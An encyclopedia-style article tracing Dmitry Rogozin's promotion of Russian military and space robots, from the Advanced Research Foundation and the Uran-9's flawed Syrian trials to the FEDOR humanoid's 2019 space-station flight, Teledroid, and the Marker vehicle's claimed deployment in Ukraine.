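# Dmitry Rogozin and Russia's combat robots

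## Rogozin's case for combat robots as deputy prime minister, 2011–2018

Dmitry Rogozin (born 1963) is a Russian nationalist politician who oversaw Russia's defence and space industries as deputy prime minister from December 2011 to May 2018. He used the post to promote military robots. He took a degree in journalism at Moscow State University, fought as a volunteer in the 1992 war over Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova, and entered the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, in 1997. In 2003 he co-founded Rodina ("Motherland"), a nationalist party that won 9.2% of the vote that year. He gave up its leadership in 2006. From 2008 to 2011 he was Russia's envoy to NATO, where he opposed membership for Ukraine and Georgia. While in politics, he also earned a doctorate in weapons theory and military-technical policy.

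As deputy prime minister, Rogozin supervised the arms makers and worked through the Military-Industrial Commission, the government body that coordinates them. The Defence Ministry, not Rogozin, commanded the armed forces and decided what they bought. Sergei Shoigu led the ministry from November 2012. The ministry also had its own research plans. The Moscow Times (2013) reported that in April 2013 a general presented a new ministry system for developing military technology and assured journalists that it would not duplicate the research fund Rogozin had just helped to create. Rogozin could find money for a prototype and show it to the public, but the troops would get a robot only if the ministry wanted one.

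### From remote control to autonomous weapons

Russian officials use "combat robot" for almost any armed machine without a crew, so the term doesn't specify who or what aims the weapons. One example is the Uran-9, an unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) that weighs about ten tons and carries a cannon, a machine gun and anti-tank missiles.

In its simplest mode, the Uran-9 is teleoperated. A person at a control post some distance away watches the camera picture, steers by radio and fires the weapons. If the radio link breaks, no one can drive the vehicle or fire its weapons. Software can take over part of this work. According to the encyclopedia entry *Uran 9*, the manufacturer advertises a vehicle that can follow a set route, detect and avoid obstacles, and keep its sights on a target automatically. A person still has to approve each shot, which is called having a human "in the loop". If the software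 also chose the targets and opened fire, while a supervisor watched and could call off the attack, the human would be "on the loop". With or without a supervisor, the Uran-9 would then be an autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has switched it on.

Neither case describes the real vehicle. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian military technology at the US research organisation CNA, noted in *Red Robots Rising* (2017) that the director of the company that makes the Uran vehicles had promised to leave the final decision on firing to humans, to prevent "robots rebelling against operators due to programming errors". In *Russian Robotics*, a study for the US Army, Thomas (2021) cites two Russian military analysts who wrote in 2019 that only a human, working by remote control, was trusted to open fire. Thomas also found that Russian authors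 sorted robots into three generations: controlled devices, semi-autonomous ones, and autonomous ones that would need self-learning artificial intelligence. The first was by far the most common. Bendett et al. (2021) likewise concluded in *Advanced military technology in Russia* that human operators remotely controlled practically all such systems in the Russian arsenal, whether officials called them robotic, unmanned or autonomous.

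At least one announcement from Rogozin's time used the term "battle robots" loosely. In August 2014 a Defence Ministry spokesman told journalists that "battle robots" would guard missile launch sites by 2020, but he also described the machine as a "remote-controlled firing system". It weighed 900 kilograms, carried a 12.7-mm machine gun and could fight for up to ten hours, according to The Moscow Times' *Battle Robots to Guard Russian Missile Silos by 2020* (2014).

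### The Advanced Research Foundation

Rogozin's most lasting contribution to Russian robotics was a state fund for high-risk defence research. In 2010 Dmitry Medvedev, then president, said that Russia had no effective state body for defence research comparable to DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Rogozin took up the idea once in office. By April 2012 he was telling a defence magazine that the Military-Industrial Commission had finished a draft law, according to Altair's *FR tworzy fundusz badań obronnych* (2012). Putin sent the bill to parliament in June. RIA Novosti's *Russia to Take on 'High Risk' Defense Research Projects* (2012) quotes Rogozin as saying that the new fund would take on "all high-risk and fundamental research projects" in the defence industry. The Duma passed the bill on 28 September, the upper house approved it on 10 October, and Putin signed it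 on 16 October 2012.

The law gave the Advanced Research Foundation (ARF) a mandate that ends well before manufacture. According to Siberian Federal University's *Принят закон о Фонде перспективных исследований* (2012), the foundation studies threats to national security, chooses directions for high-risk research, commissions work on promising ideas, and develops them until theory or experiment has shown that practical use is feasible. The state owns the results. The foundation is governed by a board of fifteen, with seven members representing the government, seven representing the president, and the general director, according to the law-firm bulletin *CIS Legal Update* (2013). In January 2013 Rogozin announced on Facebook that Putin had made him its chairman. Putin chose Andrei Grigoryev, a retired lieutenant general, as general director. Rogozin had said he wanted "a fireball" in the post,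 according to Medetsky (2013), *Military Research Agency Chief Appointed*, but the defence journalist Alexander Golts told Medetsky that he had heard nothing noteworthy about Grigoryev.

Accounts differ on who oversaw the foundation. RIA Novosti's *Putin Signs 'DARPA' Future Research Fund Bill* (2012) put it under both the Defence Ministry and the government. TASS reported in January 2013 that it would answer to the government as a whole, unlike DARPA, which belongs to the US Defense Department, and quoted Rogozin as wanting research for the Interior Ministry and the security service too. The TASS account fits better with Rogozin's position as head of the board and with the Defence Ministry's decision to run its own research system.

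The foundation began small. Medetsky gives its starting budget for 2013 as 150 million roubles, which Rogozin hoped to raise to at least 3 billion a year. That August the board approved a first three-year programme of eight projects. The Moscow Times' *Kurchatov Institute Developing Robot Soldiers* put the year's federal money for them at 2.3 billion roubles, about 170 million of it for the "soldier of the future". A representative said this project aimed to get people out of the line of fire and let them control the robots that fought in their place. For 2014 the foundation received 3.3 billion roubles, or about $100 million. Panin (2014), in *Weapons Research Agency Strives To Rival U.S. Counterpart*, treated this as a rise from 2.3 billion, while the foundation's spokesman, in RIA Novosti's *Russian Military Research Agency to Get $100M in 2014* (2014), called it a cut of 12.5%, which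 would put the 2013 figure nearer 3.8 billion. By either account, the money was a small fraction of DARPA's $2.8 billion. The foundation had 30 staff, about a third of the planned number, and they had picked 12 projects from more than a thousand proposals.

Rogozin planned for task forces, staffed largely from universities, to spend three to five years finding out whether an idea could work. The method later became more formal. The Advanced Research Foundation's *О Фонде перспективных исследований*, a presentation with data to 2023, describes laboratories that recruit mainly young specialists by competition at above-average pay. They may spend no more than 10% of a project's price on overheads and may not make a profit. The largest projects can cost up to 2 billion roubles over two or three years. The foundation aims to deliver a team, a technology and a demonstrator. It counted 878 pieces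 of intellectual property from its first decade, of which it had passed 253 to federal bodies and state corporations and licensed 514 to other organisations. These figures don't show how many results ended up in weapons that soldiers use.

The foundation resembles DARPA in purpose, since both pay for military research too risky for an ordinary arms contract. The comparison is weak in other respects, and money is the lesser problem. Igor Korotchenko, editor of the magazine *National Defence*, told Panin that Russia lacked the specialists to spot promising fields, that most of the projects rested on past research, and that Russian planners looked three to five years ahead while DARPA looked ten to twenty. Golts also complained about the lack of expertise, and added that secrecy would keep useful technology out of civilian hands. Korotchenko still thought the idea promising and the foundation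 too young to judge. Seven years later Bendett et al. partly confirmed the criticism. They reported that the early programme did feature Soviet-era projects that other companies had developed, though it had since widened to artificial intelligence and unmanned vehicles, including the experimental Marker. Putin had warned against "sand castles" and "groundless fantasies" at a meeting on the foundation's work in January 2014.

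### Rogozin's reasons, and the machines he had in mind

Rogozin's public argument for robots began with reducing casualties. In mid-May 2013 he said that Russian experts were developing robots to neutralise terrorists, limit losses in terrorist attacks and evacuate the wounded. On 4 June, in Kovrov, an arms-making city east of Moscow, he announced a laboratory for military robots at the Degtyarev weapons factory. RIA Novosti's *Russia to Build Military Robots Lab* (2013) reported both statements. The state and private firms would share the "battlefield robot" project, which Rogozin admitted carried serious development risks. *Laboratory of Killer Robots Already Functioning* (The Moscow Times, 2014) reported a year later that his deputy on the Military-Industrial Commission, Oleg Bochkarev, had said the laboratory was "built and already functioning" but had not elaborated on its work.

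By then Rogozin had widened the case from terrorism to war in general. Voice of Russia's *Combat robots to become Russian army new recruits* (2014) quoted him that June as saying that Russia had to fight "without any contact, so that our boys do not die". In October 2016 he also told students and young scientists in the Siberian city of Tomsk that Russia had too few people to defend so large a territory and needed new kinds of weapons to make up the difference. TASS's *Russia stakes on intelligent weapons* (2016) also reports him saying that the war in Syria had shown that the Soviet designs behind Russia's rearmament had reached their limits, and that the future belonged to "robotics and unmanned aircraft".

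Rogozin also stressed rivalry with the West throughout these speeches. Sputnik's *Russia's Androids to Surpass Western Alternatives* (2014) reported his speech at a technology forum in Novosibirsk on 6 June 2014, in which he called for robots that would "surpass their western alternatives in key characteristics". He said that talk of Russia losing its lead in robotics was groundless because the foundations had been laid in Soviet times. This was a generous assessment, since almost exactly a year earlier, on the day before Rogozin's visit to Kovrov, Shoigu had admitted that the drones, ground robots and unmanned submersibles that Russian industry was developing for his ministry were inferior to foreign ones.

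A person controlled most of the machines Rogozin described, usually from a distance. The "Avatar-style" robot he spoke of in January 2014 could instead be driven by someone sitting inside it and would adjust to human behaviour, according to Voice of Russia. The humanoid platform he praised in Novosibirsk was to have an operator in a virtual-reality helmet, according to its designers at the company Android Technics, and was meant to work in hazardous places such as nuclear sites. It became FEDOR, later famous for a video in which it fires pistols. In March 2014 Rogozin told the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* about a remote-controlled android that could drive and shoot.

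The main exception in the same interview was a combat system that Rogozin listed as capable of "delivering strikes on its own". The Moscow Times' *Russia Wants In on a Killer Robot Future* pointed out in May 2014 that he did not elaborate. Taken literally, the phrase describes an autonomous weapon, but it could equally mean a missile that guides itself to a target a person has chosen. Without a name or a specification, there is no way to tell which. Opinion in Moscow was divided over whether to take the talk of battle robots seriously. One leading analyst called it nonsense and refused to be named in connection with it, while Alexander Khramchikhin of the Institute for Political and Military Analysis thought that fully autonomous weapons would probably define future wars.

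Rogozin did want humans to keep the decision to launch a retaliatory nuclear strike. On the day of his Tomsk remarks about "intelligent weapons", he told his audience that he was not worried about giving in to NATO but feared that "man might give up the right to strike back to a machine". *Russian Deputy Prime Minister Rogozin Fears Robot-Launched Nuclear Strike* (The Moscow Times, 2016) reports that he expected hypersonic warheads to change the balance in the near future. This limit is real but narrow, because it does not address whether a ground vehicle may choose whom to shoot.

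Rogozin's reasons require different kinds of machine. A reliable long-range radio link is enough to keep soldiers out of danger. But a vehicle that needs a full-time operator does little to address his argument from population, that the country is short of soldiers. Robots save manpower only when one person can direct several of them, which requires the vehicles to do a good deal by themselves. Russian engineers were working on this. Thomas describes Unikum, a control system that can run ten robots at once, assign them roles and send them to good positions, with an operator responsible for attacks on the targets they find. Rogozin's case therefore favoured more autonomy over time, even though nearly every machine he described had a person at the controls.

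### The Defence Ministry's programme and the Uran-9 in Syria

The Defence Ministry, which would have to buy these robots, was meanwhile building its own programme. According to Bendett, arms companies had until then designed unmanned vehicles without coordination. In 2014 the ministry adopted a plan called "Creation of Prospective Military Robotics through 2025", and Shoigu became chair of a new robotics commission. A government order in February that year led to a dedicated research and testing centre. Its head said in Military Review's *Artificial intelligence recruits young scientists* that separate departments had previously handled the subject with no single clear plan. From 2016 the ministry also held an annual conference on the "robotization" of the armed forces. Bendett saw this as progress, but warned that the many offices with overlapping duties might become "their own worst enemy".

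Shoigu was, if anything, more impatient than Rogozin, and urged engineers to have robots ready for combat by 2015–17 instead of 2020. Thomas cites a writer in the Russian army's journal who expected robots to make up 30% of the army's weapons and equipment by 2025. Defence ministry officials were also more direct than Rogozin about autonomy. In February 2016 Deputy Defence Minister Pavel Popov spoke of combat robots able to act independently on the battlefield, under a single control system. The Moscow Times' *Russian Army to Introduce New 'Robot Warriors'* also quoted the military expert Viktor Murakhovsky, who saw steady progress but no "serious 'leap forward'" until artificial intelligence had developed further. Bendett et al. found that in 2021 the ministry still insisted on human control for the time being while accepting that full autonomy might be inevitable.

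In March 2018 the defence minister, Shoigu, promised serial production of combat robots. At a conference in St Petersburg on 3–6 April, Andrei Anisimov of the defence ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute presented the results of the Russian military's trial in Syria of the Uran-9, a vehicle meant to provide reconnaissance and fire support for troops fighting in towns. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* gives his main findings.

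The Uran-9's worst fault was its radio link. The manufacturer claimed a control range of at least 3 kilometres, depending on terrain and weather, but among low-rise buildings in Syria the operators managed only 300 to 500 metres. They lost control of the vehicle 17 times for up to a minute, and twice for as long as an hour and a half. Task & Purpose reported the same figures. Hills and buildings block the signal to a ground vehicle more than they do to a drone high overhead. The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* concludes that at a few hundred metres the enemy can probably shoot at the control vehicle too. Rogozin had wanted battles "without any contact", but the Uran-9's operators had to stay within rifle range, which defeats most of the purpose of using a robot.

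The vehicle also had mechanical and weapons faults. Rollers and suspension springs failed often enough to cut deployments short. The cannon worked only when the vehicle stood still, and even then there were "significant delays" between a command to fire and the shot. According to an analysis by the British arms maker BAE Systems, the sensors were also "useless" on the move because they lacked stabilisation. Overt Defense's *Russia's Killer UGV "Not Able to Perform the Assigned Tasks"* (2019), which summarises that analysis, also gives its author's estimate that UGVs would need another 10 to 15 years to be ready for such complex tasks.

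Anisimov concluded that the Uran-9 could not do the work assigned to it. According to Code and Dagger's *Tested in Syria, Russia's Ground Killbots Aren't Up to Snuff, Yet*, Bendett thought so many failures at once pointed to low autonomy, short communications range and poor command and control in Russian combat UGVs generally. More autonomy would make short range less of a problem, because a vehicle that could drive on or turn back by itself would lose much less when the signal dropped. This gives an army a practical reason to want more autonomy that has little to do with any wish to let machines choose targets. Task & Purpose later reported that the army adopted the Uran-9 despite Anisimov's findings.

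## The humanoid robot FEDOR, from the shooting range to the space station

Rogozin's best-known robot was the humanoid FEDOR. Its designers had originally intended it for neither shooting nor spaceflight. In April 2017, he published a video of it firing pistols. In August 2019, when he was head of the space corporation Roscosmos, he sent it to the International Space Station (ISS).

### A rescue robot that the rescuers did not take

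FEDOR began as a robot for disaster zones. The Advanced Research Foundation and Android Technics (also written Android Technology), which also built the Marker ground vehicle, developed it for Russia's Emergencies Ministry, according to ITMO News, a Russian university's news site. They drew on SAR-400 and SAR-401, two robots Android Technics had made for Roscosmos. The name stands for "Final Experimental Demonstration Object Research" and is also the Russian first name Fyodor.

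It isn't entirely clear who ordered the robot or when. ITMO News names the ministry as the client and dates the work from 2014, with a first prototype in 2016. The builder's project page, Android Technics' *Rescuer UCS-RS*, gives 2015–2016 and mentions only the foundation. According to Interfax's *FEDOR robot to be sent to ISS on Aug 22* (2019), Rogozin told Putin that the foundation had commissioned the work, which had been under way since 2012. Most likely the foundation paid for the development and the ministry was the intended user.

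The ministry never became a user. In *FEDOR*, an interview with The New Defence Order. Strategy, Yevgeny Dudorov, executive director of Android Technics, said the ministry "proved to be not ready" to consider humanoid robots in the near future. Android Technics then offered its results to the nuclear corporation Rosatom and to Energia, the Roscosmos company that builds Russia's crewed spacecraft.

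The robot stands about 180 centimetres tall. ITMO News gives its weight as about 160 kilograms, while IBTimes UK's *Terrifying robot trained to shoot using both hands is 'not a Terminator'* gives 233 pounds (about 106 kilograms) and a lifting capacity of 20 kilograms.

FEDOR worked mainly by teleoperation. The operator wears a rigid exoskeleton that adjusts to the body and a helmet with a screen that shows the view from the robot's cameras. Sensors in the suit measure the operator's movements. On the space station, according to Dudorov, the suit sent these measurements over USB to a laptop, where control software sent commands over Ethernet to the robot, and its motors moved the matching joints. The suit also contains motors, and the builder describes the technology as remote control "with feedback", so the operator could presumably feel some of the resistance that the robot's arms met. A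 joystick also works, but Dudorov called it less natural and less precise.

FEDOR's autonomy is harder to establish. The space magazine ROOM (2019) credited it with "a limited set of actions". IBTimes UK reported that it could walk upright, do push-ups, drill, screw in a light bulb, open a door and drive a car, but did not specify which of these tasks needed an operator. It also said FEDOR could work autonomously in response to voice commands. Hackaday's *Russian Robot to Visit Space Station* (2019) cited a press release claiming that the robot could balance itself, but described it as primarily a telepresence device and said that anything tricky probably required an operator.

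Dudorov's own forecast supports the sceptics. TASS's *Strolling into the future* reports that on the day of the launch in 2019 he predicted that a robot able to walk on its own "could emerge in 3-4 years". If the builder thought independent walking was still years away, FEDOR was not doing it in 2019, despite what the earlier footage seemed to show.

### The shooting video of April 2017

Rogozin posted the pictures and video on Twitter and Facebook on 13 and 14 April 2017. The video opens with a robotic vehicle destroying targets with a machine gun and explosives, according to Furness in *Russia's deputy prime minister insists gun-toting robot is not a Terminator*. FEDOR then appears with a pistol in each hand and knocks out its own targets. The New Daily's *Russia has built a combat robot that shoots with both hands* noted that it easily beats a human marksman.

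Rogozin's messages were somewhat inconsistent. In one, he wrote of "Russian fighting robots – guys with iron nature". In another, he wrote, "We are not creating a Terminator, but artificial intelligence", and said it would be of great practical use in various fields. Both translations come from *Robot being trained to shoot guns is 'not a Terminator'* (Sulleyman, 2017). The New Daily quotes his reasoning most fully. Rogozin wrote that combat robotics was the key to making intelligent machines, with uses in aviation and space, and that shooting practice was "a way of teaching machines to instantly set priorities and make decisions".

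Shooting could indeed give a robot practice in making quick decisions if the robot itself found the targets with its cameras, ranked them, chose when to fire, and adjusted according to its hits and misses. But the press coverage of April 2017 doesn't establish who or what aimed FEDOR's pistols. If a person in the control suit aimed them, or programmers had fixed the sequence of shots in advance, then people set the priorities, and the exercise tested little more than the robot's grip and the precision of its arms.

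Later evidence suggests that a human operator controlled the robot. In August 2019, more than two years after the video, Rogozin told Putin that engineers had so far designed the robot to function "in a copying mode". Rogozin also claimed less in his English-language tweets from 2017 than in his main argument. BGR's *Stay Calm, Citizens* reproduces one in which he wrote that the "decision-making algorithms" were "still being improved". Engineers could in theory record a human operator's shots and use them to train software later, but Rogozin doesn't mention this in his tweets.

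If FEDOR did choose its own targets, Rogozin's argument about learning is stronger, but his reassurance is weaker, because a robot that selects what to shoot and then shoots it is roughly what people mean by a Terminator. Rogozin also gave no reason why the training had to involve guns. Sorting rubble or picking the right tool under time pressure would also require priorities and quick choices, and would have suited a rescue robot better.

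Critics at the time focused on the video's military character. Brown, in *Russia's Terrifying Humanoid Space-Robot Can Shoot Guns Now*, objected that the video also showed tanks firing at moving platforms, and recalled that in 2013 Rogozin had spoken of robots that would let one soldier do the work of up to ten. BGR complained that engineers had taught the robot to fire two guns before finishing the software that would govern its decisions. This criticism and Rogozin's defence both rested on the doubtful assumption that FEDOR was making decisions.

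The video did make it harder for the project to get parts, if Dudorov is right. *Russia's Pistol-Packing Robot Is Scrambling for Parts* (Defense One, February 2019) reported that he told Russian state media that some partners who had sold the company motors refused to supply more after they saw that FEDOR had learned to shoot. The company had to develop its own. Russian parts made up about three-quarters of the robot's mass but only about 40% of its cost, because the gearboxes, sensors, motors, cameras and computers had come from abroad. Dudorov's team had considered Chinese parts but found Western ones more efficient and dependable.

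Dudorov's account is plausible, but he named no supplier in the remarks that Defense One quotes, and he had an interest in explaining why the company needed to build its own motors. Bendett told Defense One that this was the first "official ban" on Russian military robotics he had seen, but Dudorov had described companies declining to sell, not a government forbidding exports. Mikhail Kokorich, founder of the space company Momentus, suggested that Western parts had got into the robot because foreign firms don't always know which project they are supplying. He said Russian developers commonly imported components illegally under cover of other projects. Neither he nor Defense One showed that this had happened with FEDOR.

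### The flight to the space station, August–September 2019

In 2017 the plan was for FEDOR to fly in 2021, possibly as the sole passenger on the first flight of a new spacecraft, Federation. It flew in 2019 instead, because Roscosmos was launching an older type of ship, the Soyuz, without a crew. Zak explains in *Soyuz MS-14 completes pilotless ISS mission* that the agency needed to certify the Soyuz-2.1a rocket for cosmonauts after a launch failure in 2015. This was the first Soyuz transport ship to fly without people in 33 years. Technicians replaced the middle seat with a frame for the robot.

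At the Baikonur launch site in July 2019, Rogozin called the flight the first stage of work with humanoid systems that would allow Russia "to proceed further into the far space", TASS reported. He added that it would be very important for replacing humans in the riskiest tasks, including work outside space stations. On 1 August he presented FEDOR to Putin as "an aide for the crew". On its first trip, though, the robot was only meant to move its arms inside the station, controlled by a cosmonaut in a suit.

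FEDOR was also renamed Skybot F-850 for the mission and modified to meet the minimum standards for research equipment in orbit. Hackaday observed that the Russians wanted to present it as crew, whereas the American humanoid Robonaut had flown as cargo. But the robot had no part in flying the ship. Zak's cargo table lists it under "payload and experiments", and Dudorov told TASS during the flight that it was in sleep mode.

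Soyuz MS-14 lifted off from Baikonur on 22 August at 06:38 Moscow time. Two days later it approached the station's Poisk module under automatic control, but could not lock on to the docking port and began to swivel from side to side. Cosmonaut Alexei Ovchinin, watching from inside the station, called off the attempt. Zak puts the closest approach at 60 metres, while NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2019) reports that the ship stopped at about 90. The crew could have steered a Progress cargo ship by remote control, but had no equipment for doing so with this Soyuz.

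The fault was on the station. Controllers suspected a bad signal amplifier in the station's half of Kurs, the radio system that guides ships in to dock. According to Zak, the cause later turned out, apparently, to be a disconnected cable. Rogozin chaired the commission that decided what to do. On 26 August the cosmonaut Alexander Skvortsov flew another Soyuz by hand from the Zvezda module to Poisk. This freed a port with working equipment, and MS-14 docked there on 27 August.

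Skvortsov tried on the control suit the next day. On 29 August the cosmonauts moved FEDOR into Poisk, and on 30 August they began the tests. The robot didn't switch on at first. Ovchinin suggested hitting the power button with a hammer, and got it to work after 10 or 15 attempts. Skvortsov then guided FEDOR from Zvezda while Ovchinin stayed in Poisk, where a tether held the robot to the wall beside him. FEDOR handled a screwdriver and a wrench and plugged in electrical connectors. By 31 August it had also switched on a power drill and wiped its hands with a towel.

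By 3 September the crew had packed the robot back into the Soyuz. The ship undocked on the evening of 6 September and landed in Kazakhstan at 00:32 Moscow time on 7 September. The tests took up only a few days of the 17-day flight.

Within days of the landing, Dudorov told RIA Novosti that FEDOR would not return to the station. "There's nothing more for him to do there, he's completed his mission," he said, according to AFP's *Russia terminates robot Fedor after space odyssey* (2019). He also admitted that the robot could not replace people on spacewalks, the use Rogozin had described to Putin in August. Interfax has since reported that FEDOR completed its entire scientific programme. This is compatible with Dudorov's admission, because the programme mostly tested fine hand movements indoors.

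### Legs, operators and publicity

FEDOR's legs were a weakness. People in orbit move by pulling themselves along handrails, and Dudorov admitted after the flight that long legs were of no use on a spacewalk. Roscosmos said the legs had stayed immobilised throughout the trip and that it had not programmed the robot to grip the handrails. AFP noted that in footage from before the mission, the robot seemed to need support to stand even on Earth.

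Dudorov defended the human form by arguing that people use their arms for almost every job, from repairs to cooking, and that operators control a robot best when the work feels as it would if they were doing it with their own bodies. Space.com's *In Photos* notes that the robot's hands also suit ordinary human tools. These are reasonable arguments for arms and hands, but they give little reason for legs. Dudorov seems to have had doubts before the launch. In the interview in which he complained about suppliers, he suggested that four-legged robots, or "a kind of centaur" with a human torso on wheels, might be better suited to other planets.

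Rogozin accepted the point quickly. On 10 September 2019, Interfax (2019) reported that he said the next robot would have no legs, look less human, and build on work from other projects that had been suspended. Later that month he said that artificial intelligence would make up for the lost resemblance to humans, according to The Moscow Times (2019). He wanted more of it because a radio signal takes more than a second to reach the Moon, so a person steering a robot there from Earth sees the result of each movement too late, and the robot has to do more by itself.

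That was also an indirect answer to the complaint that officials had passed off operator control as intelligence. The complaint is fair for 2017, when Rogozin wrote about artificial intelligence and instant decisions, but less so for 2019, when he told the president openly that the robot copied a person. But the copying saved no labour. FEDOR's tests occupied two cosmonauts, one in the suit and the other next to the robot, with tasks either could have done faster by hand. FEDOR also never left the cabin, and teleoperation is useful in space only when the robot is somewhere the operator would rather not be.

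The flight was more successful as publicity. AFP described a storm of attention that gave light relief to an industry that had suffered a failed crewed launch and continuing delays at the new Vostochny launch site within the previous year. Roscosmos posted photographs and updates in the robot's name. FEDOR's Twitter account later caused embarrassment by accusing two former cosmonauts who had criticised the space programme, Maxim Surayev and Alexander Samokutyayev, of drunkenness. Ars Technica remarked that the posts were consistent with Rogozin's style. He denied any connection and speculated that the robot might be tweeting on its own, as reported in The Moscow Times' *Russia's Humanoid Space Robot Taken Off Twitter After Cosmonaut Spat*. The account then disappeared.

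Igor Marinin, a space expert who defended the flight, called FEDOR "the very first step" towards more advanced robots with more serious tasks. Dudorov blamed slow progress on poor organisation, saying that responsibility for robotics was "smeared" over several ministries, none of which gave it proper attention. He said that with clear goals and money, Russia could lead in space robotics within five to ten years. NASA's experience suggests that the difficulty was not only Russian. Its Robonaut 2, launched in 2011 for a similar purpose, returned in 2018 after technical problems.

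### Teledroid

Energia had a successor, Teledroid, in mind before FEDOR flew. A company presentation at a conference for the twentieth anniversary of the ISS listed it as a robot for the Russian part of the station, according to TASS. Android Technics and Energia were working on it together by 2020, and in May 2023 Android Technics expected a fully functional model by the end of that year, www1.ru (2024) reported. Teledroid reached orbit more than four years after Rogozin lost his post at Roscosmos in 2022.

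Teledroid has two arms and a torso but no legs, and weighs about 105 kilograms. Its makers designed it for the vacuum, radiation and temperature swings outside the station. In TASS's *Russia's Teledroid robot to be sent to ISS in 2026* (2026), Dudorov described a narrower job than the one Rogozin had advertised for FEDOR. The robot would prepare a work area before a spacewalk and clean it up afterwards, and people would go out only for the critical operations.

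Interfax's *Russian cosmonauts begin spacewalk training with robot assistant* (2026) describes three ways a cosmonaut can control the robot. In copying mode, it repeats the movements of a person in a suit, as FEDOR did. In supervisory mode, the cosmonaut tells it to do something, such as pick up a hammer or hand over a wrench, and it uses its cameras to carry out the order. The third mode is automatic. Yury Chebotaryov, who prepares cosmonauts for the experiment, called copying the most labour-intensive of the three, so any saving in the crew's effort will have to come from the other two. The training centre also said that voice control would be used for the first time, which suggests that FEDOR did not use the autonomous response to voice commands reported in 2017 during its flight.

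The control suit and the operator's workplace reached the station in September 2026. The robot, FEDOR's successor, followed on the cargo ship Progress MS-36, which launched on 24 November, according to the newspaper Kommersant (2026). It arrived on 26 November, and Roscosmos's current head, Dmitry Bakanov, said that it would begin work in the first quarter of 2027, Sputnik reported. The programme consists of about 40 sessions, up to half of them with a virtual robot in a simulator, according to Vesti (2026). Cosmonauts will then operate the real robot inside the station. After that, Pyotr Dubrov and Anna Kikina will mount it on the outside of the Nauka module, where it can attempt the work that Rogozin promised in 2019.

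## The Marker robot and Rogozin's drone unit in the war against Ukraine

On 15 July 2022 Vladimir Putin dismissed Rogozin as head of Roscosmos. According to DW's *Putin dismisses Russian space chief Rogozin* (2022), the Kremlin gave no reason, and Putin's spokesman said that Rogozin would get a new job "in due time". The Moscow Times noted that Russian media reported that autumn that Putin might make him envoy to the annexed regions of Ukraine, but Putin did not appoint him. Rogozin went to the occupied Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, and formed a volunteer group of military advisers called the Tsar's Wolves. According to The Kyiv Independent, Russian media said the group trained fighters for reconnaissance and assault. Rogozin mostly advertised its other job, testing new equipment near the front.

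The most detailed account of the group comes from the Ukrainian side. The Center for Journalist Investigations' *«Tsar Wolves» and Rogozin. Stolen name, serving Karadzic and lobbying business* describes a technical centre with offices in Moscow, Donetsk and the Zaporizhzhia region, schools for drone operators, and four detachments of BARS, Russia's volunteer combat reserve. The Tsar's Wolves had no legal registration, but they could test weapons in combat for arms makers. The Center explains that private companies may not try out new weapons in regular army units, and that combat tests by volunteer units in occupied territory are the best way to win a state order. In January 2023 Rogozin wrote that 15 drones had already gone through such tests.

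Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary company, accused Rogozin of doing public relations in the Donbas. The Ukrainian investigators came to a similar view, citing messages that hackers took from Rogozin and the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne published. They read these as evidence that he could order coverage from leading figures in Russian state media. Rogozin did run some risk, though, as shelling wounded him at a restaurant in Donetsk in December 2022.

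### A test vehicle with a gun

Rogozin had promoted Marker before the war. While still at Roscosmos, he announced that it had begun to patrol the Vostochny launch site, partly under remote control and partly by itself, according to Army Recognition's *Russian Marker combat anti-tank robots UGVs arrive in Ukraine* (2023). The Advanced Research Foundation (ARF) and Android Technology had unveiled the roughly three-ton vehicle in early 2019 as a test bed for machine vision, navigation and the control of several robots at once. They expected other companies to develop weapons from the results later, according to Popular Science's *Russia’s robot tanklet is being pitched as an anti-armor tool*.

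By early 2023 only five Markers existed, some on tracks and some on wheels. CNA analyst Samuel Bendett described four configurations in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The combat version can carry machine guns, grenade launchers, anti-tank missiles and small attack drones. A guard version has visible-light and infrared sensors for patrolling closed sites, and its developers tested it against small drones shortly before the invasion. Another version can carry cargo and possibly wounded soldiers.

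The reconnaissance version carries a drone on a cable. The cable supplies power, so the drone can stay up for a long time, and replaces the radio link, so there is no signal to jam. Rogozin said the drone would rise to 150 metres and see 15 to 20 kilometres. That range is well within line of sight over flat ground, where the horizon from 150 metres is more than 40 kilometres away, but how much the drone could make out at 20 kilometres would depend on its camera and the weather.

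The first version of Marker had a Kalashnikov machine gun on one side of the turret and two anti-tank guided missiles on the other, according to Rovery in *Russia's FPI unveils Marker armed UGV*. A soldier could choose the target by pointing a rifle at it. The turret then turned to the same point and the robot fired, without anyone steering the gun. Army Recognition adds that Marker could also operate autonomously "if programmed to do so", and quotes the ARF's expectation that combat robots would develop through "a gradual reduction in the role of the operator".

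There is better evidence that Marker can drive autonomously than that it can shoot autonomously. Defence Blog's *Russia unveils new modular unmanned ground vehicle* relays the ARF's account of a wheeled Marker's 30-kilometre run through snowy, partly wooded country in the Chelyabinsk region. The developers gave the vehicle the coordinates of the finish, and it plotted its own route, using cameras and neural networks to detect trees, ravines and bushes and steering around them. The run took an hour and a half, an average of 20 kilometres an hour. Bendett writes that in 2021 several Markers also crossed forest on their own to a destination their developers had chosen. These are respectable results for a research vehicle, but the vehicles faced no gunfire, jamming or mines.

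### The claims of January and February 2023

On 15 January 2023 Rogozin announced that Marker would soon have its "baptism of fire in Donbas". Four days later, according to the Center for Journalist Investigations, he was due to meet Dmitry Medvedev, deputy head of Russia's Security Council. In a document for the meeting, which Suspilne published, he proposed that the state make the Tsar's Wolves an official expert body for assessing privately developed drones. If the document is genuine, he was promoting the robot while seeking a government role for his group, and publicity about an anti-tank robot may have helped his case.

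Ukraine's allies were then promising it more than 100 Western tanks, including 31 American Abrams and about 80 German Leopard 2s. On 26 January Rogozin told the state news agency RIA Novosti that the attack version of Marker should be ready to destroy the tanks, "along with the crews", by the time they arrived. The Debrief's *Russia Wants To Use Robotic Tanks To Combat Advanced Western Armor* quotes him as saying that the robot would "automatically detect and hit" Abrams, Leopards and other vehicles, using an electronic catalogue of images in its control system. Hauptman (2023) reported in *Russia says it will fast-track testing of tank-killing robot in Ukraine* that Rogozin intended to send four of the five Markers.

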